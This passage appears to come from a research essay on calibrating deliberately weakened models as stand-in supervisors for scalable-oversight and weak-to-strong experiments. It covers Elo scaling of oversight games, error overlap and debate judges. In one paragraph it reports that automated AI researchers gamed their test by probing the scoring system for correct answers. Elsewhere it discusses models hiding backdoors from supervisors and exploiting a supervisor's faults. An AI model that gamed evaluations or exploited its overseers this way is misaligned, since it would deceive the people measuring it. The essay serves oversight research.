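Bad critiques can lower a model's accuracy. Given four attempts at each GPQA question and no critiques, the larger Phi-4 model found the right answer at least once for 74.7% of the questions. Reusing a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one raised this to 80.3%, and reusing one that had done the opposite lowered it to 68.2%. The experimenters picked these critiques using the correct answers, so the two figures show how much critique quality can matter, not what a weak critic would achieve by itself.

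They also trained strong models on only the critiques that led to a correct revised answer. Choosing these critiques requires the correct answers, which a weak supervisor is supposed to lack. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints, but fell to 39.3% by the last.

A researcher can calibrate a weakened critic by having the strong model revise a fixed set of first answers with and without the critique, then counting how many wrong answers the critique helps to correct and how many right answers it spoils. A critic that corrects 12 answers and spoils 10 has the same net effect as one that corrects 2 and spoils none, but it is riskier for a strong model to rely on.

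When the weakened model serves as a judge, researchers can measure how well it solves the problems itself, how well it judges solutions without help, and how often it follows up a critic's claim. Only the second measurement should determine how much to weaken the model. The other two help explain why a protocol works or fails with that judge.

### General ability and oversight skill

Engels and colleagues relate general ability to skill at a particular kind of oversight by giving each model several Elo ratings. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Each model also has two ratings for every oversight game, one as the supervisor and one as the opponent that tries to defeat oversight. If the supervisor's rating in a game is E_S and its opponent's is E_O, the supervisor's chance of winning is:

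p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_O − E_S) / 400))

They describe the link between a model's general rating g and its rating in a game by a curve with three parts:

- E(g) = E_low, if g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E_low + α(g − g₁), if g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E_high, if g ≥ g₂

The curve is called a double ReLU because it is the difference between two ReLU functions, each of which is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. The slope α is how many points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

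The same gap in general rating can therefore have very different effects on the supervisor's chance of winning. A supervisor that is evenly matched with its opponent wins 50% of the time. If its general rating is lowered by 400 points and α = 1 over the whole range, its chance of winning falls to 9%. If α = 0.5, its rating in the game falls by only 200 points, and it still wins 24% of the time. On either flat part of the curve, its chance of winning stays at 50%.

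The effect of widening the gap also depends on which model changes. In the debate games, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' hardly changed, so weakening the judge should harm oversight much more than strengthening the debaters by the same amount. When models had to hide or find backdoors in code, the hiders' ratings rose steeply with general ability and the supervisors' were nearly flat. Strengthening the model that hides the backdoors would therefore affect the outcome, but weakening the supervisor might make little difference.

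At a general gap of 400 points, the highest estimated success rate is 51.7%, for debate, only slightly above the 50% that a judge would achieve by picking a side at random. The estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, each with a smaller gap, and use the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. They also extrapolate beyond the data, since the general ratings of the 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

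Researchers can't place a dose on this scale until the weakened copy has its own ratings. For the general rating, people would have to compare its answers with those of models already on Chatbot Arena. That rating could be misleading if the weakening has damaged the copy's prose more than its judgement, because voters may mark it down for style. Engels and colleagues concede that Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability and may partly reflect what people like.

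For the rating in a game, the copy has to play as supervisor against several opponents with known ratings. Suppose it wins 36 of 100 games against an opponent rated 1200. Its own rating is then:

1200 + 400 × log₁₀(0.36 / 0.64) ≈ 1100

With only 100 games, the true rating could plausibly be anywhere from 1030 to 1170. Playing against more opponents would narrow the range and reveal whether the copy does unusually badly against particular ones, which a single rating does not show.

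The curve that relates general ability to oversight skill in ordinary models may not apply to a weakened copy, because deliberate weakening can change how the two are related. For example, a judge that cannot see the story keeps most of its general ability but does very badly in a debate about it. Researchers therefore can't infer a weakened copy's oversight skill from its general rating, or the reverse.

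### When a result does not transfer

Even a careful measurement of the gap applies only to the task, questions and pair of models used. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained weak supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another kind for the student. PGR was usually lower than when the two kinds matched, and sometimes negative, which means the student performed worse than its supervisor.

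A student may do badly on new data because the dataset changed rather than because its supervisor was weak. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measures both effects in models that predict which of two replies people prefer. Strong models trained on correct labels from one dataset scored on average 5.22 points lower on other datasets than strong models trained on those datasets. The best weak-to-strong method in the comparison scored 5.45 points lower, so weak supervision accounted for only about 0.2 points of the shortfall. A study that tests its student on new data also needs to test a model trained on correct labels from the old data, or it will attribute the effect of changing datasets to weak supervision.

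Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers shows that a method with a high PGR in one setting may not work in others. The automated researchers reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences with two small Qwen models, but their second-best method, which reached 0.75 on mathematics, made the student worse on code. The method that Anthropic then tried on Claude Sonnet 4 improved the model's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

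Anthropic's summary describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the most effective one, but the full report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. The method estimates which of the weak supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's own preferences. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, at least when the researchers asked it to choose between A and B in a single token. The trial is evidence only that one method failed to transfer in one set-up. The method that reached a PGR of 0.97 remains untested on a production model.

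The automated researchers could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect made the test set part of the search. In an extreme case, one trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing the prediction for one example and seeing whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

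A human researcher who tries many doses, seeds and prompts against the same test can similarly overfit to it without meaning to. Besides using fresh questions, researchers can reduce this risk by setting aside a few noise seeds and a second pair of models until the method is final.

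## Whether a weakened copy errs like a weaker supervisor

Careful calibration can establish that a weakened supervisor is right 65% of the time, but not which questions it gets wrong. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can fail on different questions, so a model may learn different things from each.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and gets 300 labels wrong. If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels are right in any group of similar answers, so a model that learns the majority label for each group can become almost perfectly accurate. Now suppose the supervisor instead mislabels exactly the 300 answers that are longer than a page. A model that learns to reverse its verdict on long answers fits all 1,000 labels but is right only 70% of the time. Extra data help when the errors are random, but when the errors follow a pattern like this one, they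 only make the wrong rule easier to learn.

Reinforcement learning makes systematic errors more harmful because the supervised model determines which answers the supervisor judges. If the supervisor rewards long wrong answers, the model can write more of them, and the supervisor's accuracy on its work will fall below 70%.

Anthropic proposed testbeds for studying this problem in its 2025 research recommendations. Researchers would start with a student model and a known true reward, R*, and look for methods that use the student's help to turn a flawed proxy reward, R, into one closer to R*. A weakened supervisor could supply R, but only if R − R* contains a pattern that the student can learn. The Codenames supervisors had such patterns because the experimenters wrote them in. Weakening a model with fresh noise on every pass may add hardly any pattern for the student to learn.

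### Same accuracy, different errors

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the two kinds of error. They recorded the activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family as it read science questions, and trained linear classifiers, which served as supervisors and students, to predict the right label from them. The supervisors could use only the first k activations for each question, while the students could use all of them, so a student could always reproduce its supervisor exactly. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

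Students trained on these labels did little better than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the errors. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on those became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations. The students were about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

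These supervisors resemble weakened copies because each has only some of the student's features. It is a guess that the result extends from linear classifiers to pruned or noised language models, but if it does, a strong model might imitate the errors of its own weakened copy unusually easily.

Burns and colleagues also compared real weak-model labels with simulated ones on several language tasks. They started from the correct labels and flipped some of them until the error rate matched that of the weak model. Different versions had the errors in different places:

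- on random questions
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where a strong model trained on correct answers was least confident
- on the questions where that model was most confidently correct

The PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all had the same accuracy. With real weak-model labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. Students learned the errors much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

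In an extreme test, the experimenters made the supervisor's errors trivial to imitate. They added a sentence to every question, giving the weak model's label and asking the student for its opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term described earlier.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results too optimistic, because future models will have learned from human text to predict human mistakes. If the original model can easily predict a weakened copy's errors, using that copy as the supervisor could bring an experiment closer to that situation. However, when Burns and colleagues added random noise to weak labels, students found the labels harder to imitate but became no more accurate.

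### How much two models' errors overlap

To compare supervisors by their errors, researchers need a measure that allows for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent (0.9² + 0.1²). An older measure called error consistency subtracts this chance agreement:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. For two models that are each right 65% of the time, c_exp is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. If they are right or wrong together on 80% of questions, k is (0.80 − 0.545) / 0.455 ≈ 0.56. k is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions.

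Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this into a measure they call CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their first choices. The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities.

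CAPA's use of probabilities is a drawback when measuring weakened copies. Suppose two identical models always give 70% to one of two options and are right 70% of the time. Error consistency scores them 1, but their CAPA is only about 0.14, because two independent draws from the same uncertain model often differ. Noise and compression tend to spread a model's probabilities more evenly, so CAPA could fall even if the copy still preferred the same answers. Researchers should therefore also calculate the overlap from the verdicts alone.

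Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study judges. Nine language models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. The 8,707 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because more accurate models both resemble good judges and deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% compared with 41%).

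The researchers then ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors initially differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Charikar and colleagues' misfit theory relates a student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor after training. Error similarity can be measured before training, which makes it more useful for choosing a supervisor.

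A supervisor whose errors differ from the student's can also teach the student something new. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that a strong model trained on correct answers got right and the supervisor got wrong. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the second figure to knowledge that the supervisor passed on, though some of it could come from chance differences between training runs.

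The supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5%, and strong models trained on correct answers 86.3%, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 3.3/7.1 ≈ 0.46. Goel and colleagues argue that the true ceiling is 89.2%, because a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's. With that ceiling, PGR falls to 3.3/10 = 0.33.

Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more capable models made errors that were more alike, even across developers. All of these results are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that establishing a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

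### Does a weakened copy keep the original's blind spots?

Suppose a supervised model answers 85 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. An unrelated supervisor with 65% accuracy and independent errors would answer about 10 of the other 15 correctly and could catch those mistakes. A weakened copy of the model, also with 65% accuracy, might repeat all 15 of the model's errors and add 20 new ones. It would then catch none of the model's mistakes, and its error consistency with the model would be about 0.49.

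Real supervisors fall between these extremes. Unrelated models share some errors because some questions are hard for all of them, and damaging a model can correct some of its wrong answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models with almost the same accuracy as the original still differ from it on many answers, with some changing from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit quantization disproportionately harms performance on questions where the original model already had low confidence.

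This suggests that a compressed copy mostly changes its answers where the original was unsure, and keeps the answers on which the original was confidently wrong. An unrelated weak model has a better chance of getting those questions right, so a degraded copy would share more of the supervised model's blind spots than an unrelated model of equal accuracy. This conclusion is an inference, because the compression studies compared copies with their originals, not with unrelated models, and did not use the copies as supervisors.

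A weakened copy is also less likely to share the original model's errors under some weakening methods than others. A judge that cannot see a story has to guess, so it inherits few of the original's errors about that story. Unlearning gave the Python novice misconceptions that the original never had. Fresh noise adds random errors to the inherited ones, and averaging several votes could remove the random errors but not the inherited ones.

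If copies do share more blind spots, an experiment on catching errors will make oversight look harder than it would be with an unrelated supervisor. The effect on weak-to-strong training is less clear. The copy probably knows little that the original doesn't, so it can teach the original almost nothing new, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest the gain would be small. But the original already knows the right answer to every question that only the copy gets wrong, which may help it overrule the copy's incorrect labels.

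Using several copies will not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) warns that models can agree because of a shared bias or a memorised shortcut. Five noised copies of one model may all vote for the same wrong answer because they inherited the same error.

### Evidence from guiding image generators

Research on image generation has tested more directly whether a damaged model errs like a naturally weaker one. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, improved the images by having a weaker model make the same prediction at each step and then moving away from it:

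guided prediction = strong + (w − 1) × (strong − weak)

Guidance works if the weak model makes the same errors as the strong one, only larger. Suppose the strong model's prediction is too high by 1 and the weak model's is too high by 3. With w = 1.5, the guided error is 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 0. Now suppose the weak model is a damaged copy that is also too high by 1, and the damage adds an error of 2 in some unrelated respect. The two models don't differ in the first error, so guidance leaves it at 1. In the unrelated respect, guidance adds an error of 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1.

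The results fit this account. Karras and colleagues measured quality by FID, which compares generated images as a group with real ones (lower is better). Without guidance, their main model scored 2.56. With a smaller guide that had a sixteenth of the training, it scored 1.34. Guides made by artificially degrading the main model did not work at all. When the main model was already quantized, quantizing it further did not produce a useful guide either.

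In a controlled test, Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged both the main model and its guide. They applied 5% dropout to the main model, which worsened its FID to 4.98, and 10% to the guide. Guidance brought the FID back to 2.55, almost exactly that of the undamaged model. When they instead added different amounts of noise to the two models' input images, guidance gave a similar recovery, from 3.96 to 2.56. Guidance did not help when one model had dropout and the other had input noise. They conclude that the two models' degradations have to be compatible.

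Gu and Hou (2025) argued in *In-situ Autoguidance* that dropout should be the most compatible degradation possible, because the damaged model has the same weights as the original. Their experiment does not support this. Guiding the same main model with a dropout copy gave an FID of 2.57, no better than without guidance, and worsened a second quality measure from 68.6 to 90.1.

Results for text generation are more mixed. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models that write text. Dropout copies of the main model helped slightly as guides, but less than small networks that made their own predictions from the main model's early activations. A separately trained one-layer transformer barely worked. Earlier checkpoints of the main model worked only if they came from a stage of training when it still produced very repetitive text. Later checkpoints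 failed, although they resembled the finished model more closely, so similarity alone does not make a good guide. The rounded and pruned copies of ordinary language models in *Weaken to Strengthen* did provide a useful contrast for training.

A model with less training and a model with artificial damage can make different errors even if both are clearly worse than the original. Researchers therefore can't assume that noise or quantization reproduces the errors of a smaller or less trained supervisor. This conclusion extends a result about image quality to supervisors' verdicts, and nobody has tested whether it holds there.

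The advice on choosing a weak model for guidance does not apply to supervision. Guidance subtracts the weak model's prediction, so it works better when both models make errors in the same places. Supervision uses the weak model's judgement directly, so errors that both models share go undetected.

### People and models judging the same debates

A weakened model often stands in for a human supervisor, who may differ from any model. Carro, Mester and colleagues had people and language models judge the same kind of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. Judges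 chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The human judges were not experts, and each saw only one debate.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

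Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The people and most of the models started from such different positions that the table can't show how they would compare at equal ability. The models already knew most of the facts, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as in the hidden-story experiments.

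The researchers also lowered the model judges' starting accuracy by giving them beliefs. For each topic, a prompt told the judge something true or something false, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers sorted the human judges by their existing beliefs.

| General belief | People, before and after | Claude Sonnet 4, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7%, 70.2% | 91.4%, 93.4% |
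| False | 20.0%, 44.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| All judges | 41.3%, 57.6% | 52.3%, 50.8% |

The model's overall accuracy was now much closer to the human level, but its errors were more systematic. The model followed its assigned belief almost every time, whereas people's general beliefs only partly determined their answers. Debate more than doubled the accuracy of people with a false belief but slightly reduced the accuracy of the model with a false belief. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the model to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. As with novice prompts, it is hard to tell whether the judge is mistaken or just following instructions.

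The paper's results are weaker than its title suggests. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains. The 16-point gain reported for humans may also be too high. It comes from 92 people, but participants in two other conditions also gave a verdict after reading a debate, before they discussed it with anyone. Across all three groups, about 320 people, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points. Carro and colleagues add that no domain experts checked the statements, that the task involves little multi-step reasoning, and that some of the judges were not much weaker than the debaters.

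Experiments with panels of models give some evidence on shared errors. After seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and discussed it, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. In panels that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not come only from mixing models.

One possible reply to the study is that model judges need not imitate people. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 judged Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from the same developer. Developers may come to rely on this arrangement, as in the chains of oversight that Engels and colleagues analysed. If they do, a model judge's failures, including any blind spots it shares with the model it judges, are direct evidence about a realistic case. This reply is an inference from the study's choice of models, and it supports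 the use of real predecessors more strongly than the use of degraded copies. A predecessor may make errors that its successor no longer makes, while a degraded copy starts with the successor's own errors and adds damage that no earlier model had.

### The matched-accuracy comparison

A researcher can test whether a weakened copy is a good substitute for a weaker supervisor by comparing it with a naturally weaker model of the same accuracy. Equal accuracy is not quite enough to make it a good substitute, as this invented example with 1,000 solutions shows.

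| | Naturally weaker model | Weakened copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 450 of 700 | 550 of 700 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 100 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |

A model trained against the copy would earn a reward for two thirds of its wrong solutions, twice as many as with the other supervisor. The researcher should therefore match the two acceptance rates separately. The comparison then has five steps:

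1. Decide whom the weakened supervisor stands for, and choose at least two naturally weaker models of that kind. If it stands for a predecessor, use earlier models from the same developer. If it stands for people, include some human judges.
2. Weaken several copies of the strong model until their acceptance rates match those of the naturally weaker models, using the calibration procedure described earlier.
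3. Compare their errors on fresh questions. Calculate the error consistency of every pair of supervisors, and count how many of the supervised model's own mistakes each one accepts.
4. Run the oversight experiment once with each supervisor and keep everything else the same.
5. Swap the supervisors, so that each one judges the work of models trained against the others.

In step 3, some disagreement comes from the software rather than the weakening. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changed answers beyond the number caused by restarting a model or processing questions in different batches. Running each supervisor twice gives a similar baseline. The naturally weaker models provide another, since they also disagree somewhat with each other. A copy passes if it differs from them no more than they differ among themselves.

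If the copy's errors and the results of the oversight experiment both match those of a weaker supervisor, the copy is a reasonable substitute on that task and with that method. If its errors differ but the oversight method helps every supervisor about equally, the conclusion doesn't depend on where the errors fall and is more convincing than a result from one kind of supervisor. If both differ, the results apply to supervisors with the copy's particular handicap, such as not having read the text, and not to weaker supervisors in general.

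Even if the errors match at first, the results can diverge during training. The supervised model has then probably found weaknesses that the test questions did not cover, and the swap in step 5 can help locate them. Work that fools only the supervisor used in training exploits that supervisor's particular faults. Work that fools the weakened copies but not the naturally weaker models exploits something the copies share, either an error inherited from the original or a side effect of the weakening. Having the unweakened original judge the same work would distinguish the two, since only an inherited error should fool it as well.

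Similar results are weak evidence if the experiment is small. In the earlier example with 500 questions, the standard error of one PGR was about 0.12, so the standard error of the difference between two PGRs would be about 0.17. Two supervisors whose true PGRs are 0.4 and 0.7 could easily appear to match.
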